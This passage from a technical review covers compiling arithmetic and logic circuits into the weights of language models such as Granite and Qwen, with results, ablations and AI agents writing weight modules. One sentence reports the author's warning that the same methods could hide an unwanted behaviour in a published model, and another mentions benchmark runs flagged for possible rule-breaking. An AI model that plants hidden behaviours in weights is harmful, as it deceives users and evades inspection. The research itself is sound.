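Each neuron in the sum amplifies its inputs about 1.73 times as much as the one before it. With $t = e^{k\Delta} r$, neuron $k$ contributes $v/r$ multiplied by a constant and by $t^2/(1+e^t)$. The last factor is close to zero when $t$ is very small or very large, so only a few neurons contribute much. If $r$ is 1, the two neurons with $t$ at 1.73 and 3.00 supply nearly 60% of the total. If normalisation shrinks everything tenfold, the main contributions come from neurons about four places further along, and the sum stays the same. Sah proves that with infinitely many neurons, the spacing between them causes a relative error below 0.0000063.

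A carry also needs a threshold. Sah proves that a single MLP layer of this kind can't provide one that works at every scale, because its output shrinks at least as fast as the square of the normalisation factor. The circuit therefore uses two layers. The first computes a signal $p$ that is large if a column's total is above the threshold and extremely small if it is below. The next layer uses the same series to divide $p$ by itself, which gives 1 if $p$ is large enough for the neurons to respond and almost 0 otherwise. For a column total of 15, the threshold at 9.5 gives 1 and the one at 19.5 gives 0, so the carry is 1.

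### Moving digits, making room and producing the answer

Granite's attention encodes position by rotation. It turns pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, and every pair turns at its own speed. If a head is looking for the token at a certain distance, a token $\delta$ places away from the right one gets a score proportional to

$$S(\delta) = \sum_m w_m \cos(\delta\,\omega_m)$$

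where $\omega_m$ is the speed of pair $m$ and $w_m$ its weight. Many pairs turn so slowly that their cosine stays near 1 for hundreds of tokens. With positive weights, wrong tokens therefore still score at least 0.61 when the right one scores 1. Sah mixes positive and negative weights so that the right token scores 1 and every token up to 1,024 places away from it scores below −0.35. Tokens with nothing to send score 0 and carry nothing. If the position that a head is looking for is empty, the head settles on one of those tokens instead of fetching a wrong digit.

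In Qwen, Sah uses the DeltaNet layers, but in the opposite way from Agrawal. The circuit sets $\alpha$ to zero, which wipes the memory at every token, and moves digits with a short convolution that reaches up to three tokens back. Several convolutions in a row reach nine tokens. The convolution's output goes through SiLU, which would distort the numbers, so Sah sends each number through twice with opposite signs and subtracts the results, because $\text{SiLU}(u) - \text{SiLU}(-u) = u$. For 2, the two outputs are 1.76 and −0.24, and their difference is 2.

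The circuit also needs space in the residual stream, but the host already uses every direction to some extent, so Sah lengthens Granite's vectors from 2,560 entries to 3,700 and Qwen's to 5,115. The added entries are nearly zero, which lowers the average size that normalisation divides by. Without a correction, Granite's own signals would come out 1.20 times too large and Qwen's 1.41 times too large. The correction is to multiply the host's normalisation weights by $\sqrt{d/(d+K)}$, where $d$ is the old width and $K$ is the number of added entries.

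The circuit recognises a "7" by marks in the added entries of that token's embedding. Qwen uses the same table for its input and output embeddings, so these marks would also change the score of "7" as an output. Sah puts each mark in two entries, which the final normalisation multiplies by 255 and −255, so their effects on the score cancel unless the circuit writes an answer there.

### Results on 1,200 problems

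Sah tested both hosts on 1,200 problems with numbers of one to six digits, scoring the first integer in each output. Accuracy rose from 15.67% to 97.08% for Granite and from 47.33% to 99.50% for Qwen. When the answer fell in the middle of a sentence and the host had to continue writing after it, Granite got 49 of 50 problems right and Qwen got all 50.

The circuit itself was even more accurate than these figures when judged only on the tokens it produced while active, at 99.17% in Granite and 100% in Qwen. Sah traced seven Qwen failures from a closely related run. In all of them, the circuit gave the exact answer and switched off, but the host model still controlled where the number ended, and Qwen added more digits. For 5853 − −5258, the answer is 11111, and Qwen extended it to 1111111111. Granite sometimes adds a decimal point and further digits, and if those answers count as wrong, its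 score falls to 90.75%.

Granite's other errors mostly come from precision. The circuit correctly computes −348 × 29 as −10092 with 32-bit numbers, but in bfloat16 one carry is off by one and the result is −9082. Column totals in a multiplication can reach 81, and bfloat16 values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, which is as large as the margin around a carry threshold. Sah proves that the carries are exact in 32-bit arithmetic, but the bfloat16 guarantee only covers totals up to 28. Qwen's perfect score in bfloat16 is therefore an empirical result that the proof does not guarantee.

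On 60 extreme problems with long carries or borrows, such as 999999 + 1 and 100000 − 1, the Qwen version made no errors and the Granite version made four.

Sah calls the 1,200 problems unseen, and none of their answers determined a weight, but failures on this set influenced the design. After the circuit in Granite missed 99939 − 3, Sah widened the range of signal sizes that some layers accept, and the final version solves that problem. The effect on the overall score is negligible. Three further sets of 600 problems each are a better check, and on these Granite scored about 92% and Qwen about 95%. Most of the drop seems to come from two deliberately awkward formats, such as "888+-25=", where the tokenizer merges the two signs and the circuit doesn't act.

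### What happens when a part is missing

Sah ran the main ablations on a different set of problems, on which both unmodified hosts did better. The table gives accuracy and KL divergence from the original model on ordinary text.

| Version | Granite: correct | Granite: KL | Qwen: correct | Qwen: KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified host | 24.7% | 0 | 73.7% | 0 |
| Full circuit | 96.7% | 0.0017 | 99.7% | 0.0008 |
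| Longer vectors, no circuit | 24.7% | 0.0017 | 73.3% | 0.0008 |
| One gate scale instead of a series | 8.3% | 0.2194 | 20.0% | 3.8330 |
| Only positive attention weights (Granite) or DeltaNet memory left on (Qwen) | 15.0% | 0.0043 | 51.1% | 0.0009 |
| No correction for the added width | 92.2% | 0.7767 | 50.0% | 2.2725 |

Lengthening the vectors without adding a circuit barely changed the host models' accuracy, so the circuit accounts for the improvement. Lengthening alone also produced the same KL divergence as the full version. The small remaining change in predictions on ordinary text therefore seems to come from the lengthening and its rounding errors, as in LM², rather than from the circuit acting when it shouldn't.

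With a single gate scale, the circuit broke and both models performed far worse than their unmodified hosts, presumably because the circuit still replaced the hosts' answers, but with wrong ones. It also badly disrupted the models' handling of ordinary text, especially in Qwen.

Leaving out the width correction hurt language performance more than it hurt Granite's arithmetic. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell by 19 percentage points in Granite and 54 in Qwen. The larger drop in Qwen is consistent with its signals being further off without the correction.

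In a second series of 150 problems, the full circuit solved every problem on both hosts. The Granite circuit solved none when it divided by a reference from its own position instead of the one that travelled with the digit. Spacing the gates more widely, with $\Delta = 1.35$, reduced accuracy to 30.0% in Granite and 47.3% in Qwen. Sah's formula gives a bound of about 7% on the relative error at that spacing, which is far too large for a column total of 81.

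Sah concludes that removing any of five main components harms either the arithmetic or the language. That is only weakly true of the paired output entries in Qwen. With a single entry per mark, Qwen still solved all 150 problems with the same KL divergence, although digit-token scores shifted by about 0.014. Qwen also kept its perfect score when the convolution carried each signal only once, because it carries digits as zeros and ones, which are easy to tell apart even after some distortion. The ablations show what this circuit depends on, but only the proof about single layers rules out other designs, and it doesn't cover layers with bias terms.

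### Clearing space in the original vector

To avoid widening the vectors, a compiler could clear some of the existing directions. Sah tried this in Granite by removing the directions in which the model's activity varied least and putting the circuit there. The circuit got 97.50% of answers correct, but perplexity on ordinary text rose from 14.3 to 1,743, and the model could no longer write. Clearing fixed entries instead raised perplexity to 44,801, and only 1.67% of answers were correct.

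The ruined model scored slightly higher on arithmetic than the intact one, which is a good reason not to judge an insertion by its arithmetic alone. The damage also helps explain why Vergara-Browne and Soto needed training to fit a program's variables into GPT-2's existing vectors. Sah allowed no training, and clearing just 48 of 2,560 directions changed the host's predictions at least 43 times as much as adding 1,140 new entries.

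### A weak trained baseline

Sah also compared the circuit with a LoRA that had about six million trainable parameters in each host and was trained on 12,800 arithmetic examples. On the problems from the ablation table, Granite scored 42.2% with the LoRA and Qwen scored 61.7%. Unmodified Qwen scored 73.7% on the same problems, so the LoRA training lowered its accuracy.

That suggests a problem with the training setup, perhaps an unsuitable learning rate or a mismatch between the training and test formats. The run lasted only 400 steps, and neither model could continue a sentence fluently after the answer. Because the LoRA performed worse than its own host, it doesn't show what training can achieve, and the comparison can't support the claim that compiling outperforms training. The unmodified hosts are a better baseline, and compiling improves on them by a large margin.

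The circuit still has the advantage of needing less data. When Sah estimated typical signal sizes from the weights alone, instead of measuring them on unlabelled text, accuracy was 96.3% in Granite and 97.0% in Qwen, so the method works reasonably well without any text.

### False triggers and ordinary language

Sah compiled handwritten conditions into the weights so that the circuit would act only on problems it can solve. It should act on two integers with an operator and an equals sign, but not, for example, on a longer expression or one containing a decimal point. When Sah removed these conditions, the circuit acted on 27% of 1,100 unsuitable prompts in Granite and 36% in Qwen.

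With the conditions in place, neither model had a false trigger in 10,400 prompts. About half the prompts came from real text, including news articles, medical abstracts and Python code. The rest were near misses, such as chained operations, dates, web addresses, decimals and numbers with seven or more digits. If the prompts were a fair sample of what users write, the true rate of false triggers would very likely be below 0.03%.

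They aren't quite a fair sample, though, because Sah knew which near misses to guard against. An earlier version of the circuit activated on all 50 prompts with a dollar sign before only the first number, until Sah added a condition for that case. Someone else's list of near misses might reveal another gap. The test also counts every activation on a valid sum as correct, even where the text calls for a different answer. In an essay about George Orwell's *1984*, "2 + 2 =" should often be followed by 5, but the circuit would presumably output 4.

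To test general ability, Sah fixed the protocol in advance and allowed each model's accuracy to fall by at most 0.75 percentage points. On 4,392 questions about science, logic, medicine and mathematics, accuracy rose slightly, from 56.47% to 56.92% for Granite and from 66.14% to 66.37% for Qwen. But when the models continued 80 open-ended prompts for 48 tokens, only 40 of Granite's continuations and 62 of Qwen's were identical to the original model's, though there was no sign that the changed ones were worse. An earlier Granite version that wrote answers one digit per token passed its arithmetic tests but did much worse on word problems.

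Sah also warns that someone could use the same techniques to hide an unwanted behaviour in a published model, and that ordinary benchmarks would be unlikely to reveal it. Inspecting the weights should work better, since the extra entries and extreme constants are easy to spot.

### A finite range of numbers

The circuit doesn't add seven-digit numbers, so the user gets the host model's own answer. This is safer than having the circuit guess, but it means the circuit never extrapolates. Its accuracy on six-digit sums applies to the range for which Sah compiled it, and the host model's ability on longer sums is unchanged.

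Supporting a larger range requires a new compilation. Sah's automatic compiler can produce versions for four to eight digits, and Sah estimates that 18 digits would need about 7,000 extra entries per vector, nearly three times Granite's original width. The largest designs also need 44 layers, but Granite has only 40. Division is possible in principle but needs more precision. A division circuit solved all 10,000 test problems in 32-bit arithmetic, but only 56.1% in bfloat16.

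Moving a circuit to a new host model also takes work. In Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a circuit for simple logical expressions failed when Sah used the upper layers, because they reuse attention keys and values from lower layers. When Sah confined the circuit to the first 19 layers, it was correct on all 64 test cases. Sah has not yet got full arithmetic working in this model.

Qwenputer doesn't have the same kind of limit, because its processor can repeat instructions for as many tokens as a program needs. It can handle longer numbers without extra layers, as long as they fit in memory and Qwen copies every digit into the request correctly.

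## Preregistered tests: circuits written into weights by an AI agent

Fitting a circuit to a particular host takes much specialised work, and in late 2026 researchers began giving that work to AI agents. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) introduced the term *weight-space programming* for this approach. A general-purpose language model inspects another network's weights, works out what they compute or should compute, and changes them without a training loop.

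In their most discussed result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 of Qwen3.5-0.8B's weights, or 0.016%, and the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. If such a small edit had taught the model mathematics, there would be little reason to compile rules into models one at a time.

### What the Qwen edit changed

When Qwen3.5-0.8B reasons at length, it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that 93.0% of answers hit the 32,768-token limit before the edit and 33.1% did afterwards. Because the unedited model finished only 7% of its answers, it could hardly score much above 7%, however good it was at mathematics.

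While the model loops, its residual stream shifts in a consistent direction, $d$. Astra's edit works against this shift. If neuron $k$ has activity $a_k$ and output weights $w_k$, it adds $a_k w_k$ to the stream. Astra subtracted some multiple $c_k$ of $d$ from the output weights of 64 neurons in layer 15 and 64 in layer 19, the locations that TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* displays. Each layer's neurons then add

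$$\sum_k a_k (w_k - c_k d) = \sum_k a_k w_k - \Big(\sum_k c_k a_k\Big)\, d$$

The first term is what the layer added before. The second pushes the stream away from looping, by an amount that depends on how active the 64 neurons are. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, point out that this is a form of activation steering, an established technique of adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity. Astra found the direction by comparing short synthetic texts with and without repetition. It also had a hint, since the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem.

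*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) gives further evidence that a push along one direction can't do much mathematics. Syed trained a small number of Qwen's weights for a few minutes and found that the most effective changes worked like a constant. Adding the same three vectors to the unedited model for every problem matched the accuracy of one such edit. A constant carries no information about the problem, so the mathematics must already have been in Qwen.

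The gain also depends on the settings used to run the model. Under Takehi and colleagues' settings, Syed got 52.1% with Astra's edit and about 45.6% with the trained edits. With only 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and a trained edit scored 39.5%. Combining Astra's edit with a trained edit at half strength gave 62.2% at the full length.

Takehi and colleagues seem to agree with their critics about what the edit did. Astra tried to improve the mathematics of Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and failed. Barry reports that Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but couldn't add an ability the model lacked. The dispute is mostly about the claim that Astra reads and writes weights "natively". *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) includes a table showing that every experiment on a real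 language model used Python, and that Astra could also run Qwen on up to 50 batches of problems. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks a good human researcher could have done all of Astra's work. Barry replaced most of Astra's eight-hour search with a standard optimisation method that took a couple of minutes and changed an eighth as many weights.

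These checks were possible partly because Takehi and colleagues released complete logs of every experiment. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) credits the team for releasing them. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports that other frontier models found the same fix for the loops.

### Agents as compilers

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write small networks from scratch. These experiments give better evidence that an agent can add an ability, because every weight starts at zero and there is no existing ability to unblock. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated them in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Given the source code of a simple version of Breakout, Astra wrote 20,486 weights in a single reply, without running any code. Its networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts, compared with 517 in the original experiment.

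Two AI models then translated one of these networks back into Python, and the Python version chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network tracks the ball, predicts where it will land and moves the paddle there. So Astra had designed a program and then used reasoning to compile it into weights, a step Tracr does by formula.

This approach works much less well without a program to compile. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, Astra's attempts averaged 50% accuracy, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82%. Factual knowledge is also hard to write into weights by hand. In Ok and Lee (2026), *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote small transformers that answered 36.1% of four-option science questions correctly, while a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B answered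 82.1% correctly.

Agents have also edited pretrained models to do a task from a few examples. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) found that in most runs the agent wrote the same internal vector the host forms when its prompt contains such examples. Finished runs matched fine-tuning in accuracy. But if prompting with a few examples produces the same vector, the edit mainly makes permanent something the host could already do.

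### Absent and blocked abilities

An ability is *blocked* if the host's weights already support it but something prevents it from showing, as looping did in Qwen. It is *absent* if the host can't do the task even with help. AI agents are bad at telling from the weights whether an ability is blocked or absent. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested agents on 42 tasks in five groups: reading weights, repairing networks, writing them from scratch, recognising impossible edits, and compressing networks without data. Scores run from 0 to 1 and include penalties for damaging other abilities, making large edits and running the network often.

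Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.829 at writing networks and 0.404 at repairing them. In the group on impossible edits, agents had to refuse requests that no small edit could satisfy and carry out others that were only difficult. The three Claude models that the benchmark tested scored between 0.49 and 0.50, about what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. (These are lower bounds, because runs that the software flagged for possible rule-breaking counted as zero until someone reviewed them.)

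Marasini and colleagues treat any edit as impossible if it needs knowledge the host model never had. That's reasonable when a small edit would have to supply a large body of facts. But the whole rule for column addition fits in a few lines, and an agent that is allowed to add neurons has room to write it. *WeightBench* therefore leaves open whether an agent can give a language model a rule it lacks.

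Rivadeneira Quintero designed an experiment to answer that question and first tested what the hosts could do with help. The hosts for the reasoning tasks were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They got each task as a direct question, then with chain of thought, then with more room to finish, and finally with the algorithm written out in the prompt. An ability counted as absent only if every result was within five percentage points of guessing.

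The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard. Three were versions of the object-tracking task, with three, five and seven objects, and Qwen failed all three. On the three-object version, it scored 38.0% with the algorithm in its prompt, just below the 38.3% threshold. Gemma failed only the versions with five and seven objects.

The other three tasks don't meet the criterion in either host. In *web of lies*, people say whether others lie, and the model must decide whether the last person tells the truth. Qwen scored 52.8% when it answered directly (guessing gives 50%) and up to 83.6% with chain of thought. A module for this task therefore speeds up something Qwen can already do more slowly with chain of thought. In *navigate*, the model must say whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the start. In *boolean expressions*, it must say whether an expression like "not (True and False)" is true.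 Both hosts could already do these two tasks fairly well at least some of the time.

For long arithmetic, the evidence that the host lacked the ability is less clear. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved none of 20 sums with 20-digit numbers using chain of thought, but in 19 cases it gave no final answer within the limit of 1,536 tokens. On multiplication, 59% of its answers reached a limit of 2,048 tokens. Some of these failures could have had the same cause as those of Qwen3.5-0.8B on MATH-500. This uncertainty matters less here than it did for Astra's edit, because the new weights calculate each digit themselves and so add a way of doing the task whether or not the host already had one.

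### What the agent could do and see

The agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5. It could study the host's weights freely, simulate designs outside the host, and add groups of attention heads and neurons to existing layers. Nearly all of these additions were behind gates. In 54 of the 55 sessions that produced a module, the original weights were unchanged; in the other, one matrix changed slightly.

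Running the host used part of a budget of 50 *passes*. Each pass covered either up to 512 prompts or a reading of internal activity on up to 1,024 texts. The agent could run the host on practice problems, up to 2,000 for each reasoning task. For arithmetic, the software blocked any number longer than 12 digits in addition or 6 in multiplication.

In one pass, the agent could also ask for its accuracy on a hidden validation set. It got one percentage for each length or task but never saw the problems themselves. The agent made at most four requests per session, and in most sessions it needed only one for addition. But the scores covered the longer numbers, so the agent could learn that its module failed at 20 digits without running a 20-digit problem. This happened in two sessions. One addition module scored 14% at 20 digits and 0% at 24, and one multiplication module scored between 52% and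 94% at 14 to 20 digits. In both sessions, the agent revised the module until it scored 100%.

Every session also started with a manual based on earlier development sessions. For multiplication, object tracking and web of lies, the manual included a working design: the algorithm, the positions in the prompt that had worked as triggers, and the mistakes to avoid. For web of lies, the algorithm is to count the words that refer to lying and answer "yes" if the count is even. On these three tasks, the official sessions show that a fresh agent can reliably turn a known design into working weights, not that it can invent one. For navigate and boolean expressions, the agent got general advice and a statement of what to compute, and had to design the circuit itself.

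An audit traced every weight of the 55 modules back to the code that produced it. In 21 sessions, some constants in the final module came from a numerical search, for example over how the host represents positions. No search used the answers to task examples, but for two modules the search used the text of practice problems to find a signal that would draw one of the host's attention heads to the start of the task. The searches don't seem to explain the results. In the second stage, which covered multiplication and the reasoning tasks, 20 of the 21 sessions without any search reached 100% on the validation set, as did 18 of the 19 whose final weights included constants from a search.

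### What preregistration fixed

Before the first session of each stage, Rivadeneira Quintero fixed the test problems, the rules for success and the sentences that would report each result. For an ability the model lacked, success required at least 90% accuracy in three of five sessions. Digital fingerprints of the files, timestamped in the Bitcoin blockchain, make later changes detectable. An evaluation program, also fixed in advance, ran each finished module once on the final test.

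This makes it much harder to pick favourable tests or drop bad sessions afterwards. Still, partial test results became visible by accident three times. After the first time, Rivadeneira Quintero wrote the rule for choosing which modules to combine, and for object tracking in Qwen the rule selected the module whose score had been visible. The early look at the score probably made little difference, because the rule was a natural one (take the best validation score, then the least side effect, then the fewest passes) and the other tracking modules were also very accurate.

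A bigger change concerned object tracking. A development module that was perfect on its own practice variants scored only 31%, 30% and 25% with three, five and seven objects when the sentences were structured differently. Rivadeneira Quintero then reclassified the first ten official tracking sessions as development and ran a new round with a better manual, which warned agents about this kind of rewriting. This all happened before the final test, but it means the later results on rewritten problems measure how well modules handle changes the agents had been warned about.

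### How one addition circuit works

The addition prompts all have the form "What is 268 + 137? Reply with only the final number." One session used 10 of its 50 passes to write a circuit of 330 neurons and 90 attention heads into six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The circuit operates only from the position where the host starts to answer onward.

The circuit first has to recognise the prompt. At the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply, a head checks whether the word "Reply" is at the expected distance before it. If it isn't, the gates stay at zero and the circuit adds nothing.

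Next, the circuit must find the digits. Each digit is one token, so the first digit of 137 is three tokens before the question mark, while the first digit of a 30-digit number would be 30 tokens before it. A group of heads therefore measures the length of the numbers and writes it into the residual stream as an angle. Like Granite, Qwen encodes position by rotation, so heads in the next layer can rotate their queries by this angle to attend the right distance back. For the first digit of the answer, they fetch the 2 and the 1 from the hundreds column.

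The host must write the 4 of 405 first, before anything has worked through the columns to its right. Two more layers compute the carry. Number the columns from the right, and let $g_j$ be true if the digits in column $j$ total at least 10, and $p_j$ if they total exactly 9. Then the carry into column $i$ is

$$c_i = \bigvee_{j<i}\Big(g_j \wedge \bigwedge_{j<k<i} p_k\Big)$$

In words, some column to the right produces a carry and every column in between passes it on. In the example, the ones column produces a carry because 8 + 7 = 15, and the tens column passes it on because 6 + 3 = 9, so the hundreds column receives a carry of 1. (The circuit checks only a limited number of columns, so a long enough run of nines can defeat it.)

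The last layer computes $(a + b + c) \bmod 10$, here (2 + 1 + 1) mod 10 = 4, and raises the score of the token "4". The host outputs that token, and the circuit repeats the process for the tens and ones columns, which give 0 and 5.

Nothing in this design is specific to 12 digits, the maximum length the agent could run, so if the algorithm is correct, it works at other lengths by construction. The test at longer lengths mainly checks whether the heads still attend to the right digits when those digits are further back.

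### Accuracy on longer numbers

All ten official addition sessions, five in Qwen2.5-1.5B and five in Qwen2.5-0.5B, produced modules that solved every test problem. The test had 100 problems at each length from 1 to 30 digits. Without a module, the 1.5B model solved at most 2% of the problems at each length from 17 digits up, and the 0.5B model solved at most 2% at each length from 9 digits up.

In both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 3 1B, all five sessions also produced a multiplication module, and the modules averaged 100.0% on the lengths that the host could not multiply on its own. These lengths include numbers of 13 to 20 digits, more than twice as long as anything the agent could run. The multiplication circuits are larger, and one that multiplied two 20-digit numbers has 100 heads and 6,252 neurons in the first 12 of Qwen's 28 layers.

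Rivadeneira Quintero also trained a LoRA on 25,600 practice examples, the number of prompts that fit into 50 passes:

| Test | Agent's modules | LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1–12 digits | 100% | 91.5% |
| Addition in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 13–20 digits | 100% | 13.0% |
| Addition in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21–30 digits | 100% | 0.0% |
| Multiplication in Qwen2.5-1.5B, absent lengths | 100.0% | 1.3% |
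| Multiplication in Gemma 3 1B, absent lengths | 100.0% | 2.1% |

(The LoRA's addition scores come from the validation set and the modules' from the final test.)

As in the comparison for Neural Comprehension, the agent started with the rule, while the LoRA had to infer it from examples. The agent could also check its accuracy on long numbers, whereas the LoRA configuration for addition was chosen using only numbers of up to 12 digits. Rivadeneira Quintero acknowledges that an ordinary LoRA isn't the best trained method for this kind of generalisation. Still, ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice material didn't teach these hosts the rule.

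The exact results also depend on the hardware. On a laptop with a different type of GPU, three of the five Qwen multiplication modules failed on a problem that all five solved on the test machines. The output was the host's own wrong answer, so small numerical differences may have kept the gates closed.

### Where the LoRA matched the modules

The LoRA did much better than the module on the reasoning tasks. The table gives the module's accuracy and then the LoRA's, in percent. "Fresh" problems are new ones in the original wording, and "rewritten" ones have different names, scenes and sentence structures.

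| Task | Qwen, fresh | Qwen, rewritten | Gemma, fresh | Gemma, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking, 3 objects | 99.1 / 100.0 | 95.7 / 48.4 | 99.8 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 40.8 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 99.4 / 86.4 | 93.7 / 35.0 | 99.8 / 24.8 | 99.8 / 20.0 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 99.2 / 80.9 | 92.7 / 28.5 | 99.2 / 15.6 | 99.7 / 12.9 |
| Web of lies | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 55.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.4 / 53.6 |
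| Navigate | 100.0 / 95.1 | 100.0 / 76.2 | 100.0 / 92.3 | 91.7 / 77.1 |
| Boolean expressions | 100.0 / 99.3 | 100.0 / 97.3 | 100.0 / 98.3 | 100.0 / 95.8 |

On fresh problems, the LoRA beat the module or came within two percentage points of it on three of the six tasks in each host. Ordinary fine-tuning is therefore often enough for short problems in familiar wording. The modules did clearly better on tracking problems with more objects and on most rewritten problems. Part of their advantage on rewritten problems may come from the warning in the manual, since someone training a LoRA could have varied the wording of the training examples if given the same warning.

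Some modules also lost accuracy when the problems were reworded. In 29 of the 35 sessions with a module for a reasoning task, the module kept 100% accuracy on all rewritten problems. The lowest accuracy was 76.8%, for a Qwen module tracking seven objects. The navigate module that Rivadeneira Quintero chose for the combined Gemma model scored 78.3% on the rewritten problems, about the same as the LoRA. It solved every problem in which the walker always faces forward, but only 57.7% of those with turns, not far above guessing. The module seems to contain a correct rule for adding up steps but to parse some of the new sentences about turning incorrectly.

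Even the rewritten problems follow fixed patterns, and Rivadeneira Quintero doesn't claim that the modules can handle free wording. The modules for the reasoning tasks switch on when they detect the fixed system message and worked examples that the benchmark puts before every question. The hosts gained the ability to do a calculation in a particular format.

### Several modules in one model

Rivadeneira Quintero then combined one module per task in each host. The BIG-Bench Hard score is the average accuracy on 24 subtasks, each rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. It rose from 19.95 to 41.05 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 10.25 to 32.86 in Gemma 3 1B. Qwen2.5-7B, nearly five times as large as Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored at most 35.01.

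The combined Qwen model scored perfectly on the six subtasks with modules, out of 24 in total, and these gave it about 25 of its 41 points. Its results on the other 18 were exactly the same as before. Its average beat the larger model's because of those six narrow tasks, only three of which (two in Gemma) needed an ability that the host lacked.

The modules had no measurable side effects in either combined model. Compared with the same hosts running in 32-bit precision, which the modules need, the combined models had zero KL divergence on the Wikipedia text and gave identical answers to 15,845 questions from five other benchmarks. Their most likely next token differed from that of the released 16-bit models at about 2% of positions, but the higher precision alone has the same effect. The LoRAs changed their hosts much more, with a KL divergence of 0.13 in Qwen and 1.18 in Gemma.

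### Failed sessions, side effects and a conflict

Of the 50 sessions in the second stage, 5 reached the 12-hour limit without producing a module. Two were for tracking in Gemma, two for boolean expressions in Qwen and one for navigate in Qwen. All five sessions count as failures under the success rules, but the averages in the table above exclude them.

Four of the 45 finished modules failed the test for side effects, and none went into a combined model. A navigate module in Gemma changed the most likely next token at 44 of every 10,000 positions in ordinary text, when the limit was 1. A multiplication module in Gemma had a KL divergence of exactly zero on a million tokens of Wikipedia text, yet it lowered accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval by 2.2 percentage points. Its gate evidently stayed closed on the Wikipedia text but opened on some of the IFEval requests.

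Modules can also interfere with each other. During development, one module's gate opened at every line break and disrupted the tracking module. After that, a module could join a combined model only if no module's answers to the practice problems changed. In Qwen, modules for all the tasks passed this check. In Gemma, combining any of the five multiplication modules with a tracking module either made the multiplication answers wrong or changed the tracking answers. The combined Gemma model therefore can't multiply long numbers, although each multiplication module worked on its own.

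## Tests that separate a general rule from memorised patterns

The addition circuits that Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote solved every sum in the final test, but that alone doesn't show that they contain the general rule. Trained networks can also solve problems that weren't in their training data, and a compiled circuit can have a flaw that random problems almost never expose. Knowing what ordinary training produces makes a perfect score easier to interpret.

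### How trained models add, and why multiplication is harder

Trained language models don't seem to add small numbers column by column. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), cited by Rivadeneira Quintero, found that these models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with a circle. Position along the line can give a number's rough size, and the angle can give its last digit. If a full turn stands for 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 7 is at 252. Adding the angles for 8 and 7 gives 540 degrees, or one and a half turns. The half turn stands for 5, the last digit of 15.

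This method computes sums instead of recalling memorised ones, but it needs accurate angles, because an error of more than 18 degrees gives the wrong digit. Mohsenvand notes that analyses of trained addition circuits have found them correct on almost all inputs, which is about what one would expect from a good approximation.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure of standard fine-tuning on multiplication to long-range dependencies. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the ones digit of the result depends on a single pair of digits, while the thousands digit depends on four pairs plus a carry that can depend on six more. The network therefore has to combine ten small products before it can write the thousands digit. It can learn the easy digits and still have no usable method for the middle ones.

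Mohsenvand trained the Qwen3.5-0.8B model on single steps of pencil-and-paper arithmetic. He then applied the model's output step to the intermediate vector after each of its 24 layers, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Up to layer 15, the correct answer ranked first for at most 13% of the arithmetic steps. It typically ranked first from layer 19 onward for addition and from layer 20 onward for multiplication.

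He then tested whether these vectors cause the answer. For example, to change a 6 to an 8, he could add the model's average vector for 8 minus its average vector for 6. After layer 20, such shifts produced the intended answer in 79 of 80 addition steps and all 80 multiplication steps, but at layer 15 or earlier they never did. The experiment locates the point where the output digit is determined, but it can't show that the network would produce the right digit for other inputs.

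### Trained models can handle longer numbers too

Changing how a network encodes position is one way to let a network trained only on short sums solve much longer ones. Abacus embeddings number each digit by its place within its own number, and position coupling gives the same position label to digits that belong in the same column. The network then doesn't have to learn how far back the matching digit is at every length. Rivadeneira Quintero's circuits also have to locate the matching digit, so they measure the length of the numbers first.

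Extrapolation also depends on the task. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* found that trained transformers can extrapolate on tasks with a short program in RASP-L, its restricted version of RASP. Writing out intermediate steps helps too. Mohsenvand lists other types of network, such as neural cellular automata, that learned to add and multiply numbers far longer than those in their training data.

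Good performance on longer inputs is evidence that the model uses a procedure that doesn't depend on length, but it doesn't indicate that someone compiled the rule. The score is also only an estimate of accuracy on problems like the ones tested.

### Starting from a compiled solution

If a simple rule and a complicated set of patterns both fit the training data, it seems natural to reward the network for simplicity. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried this with parity. Their training objective is a *description length*, the number of bits someone would need to send the correct answers to a person who has only the inputs. The sender first transmits the network's weights $h$ and then whatever information is still missing:

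$$L(h) = -\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)$$

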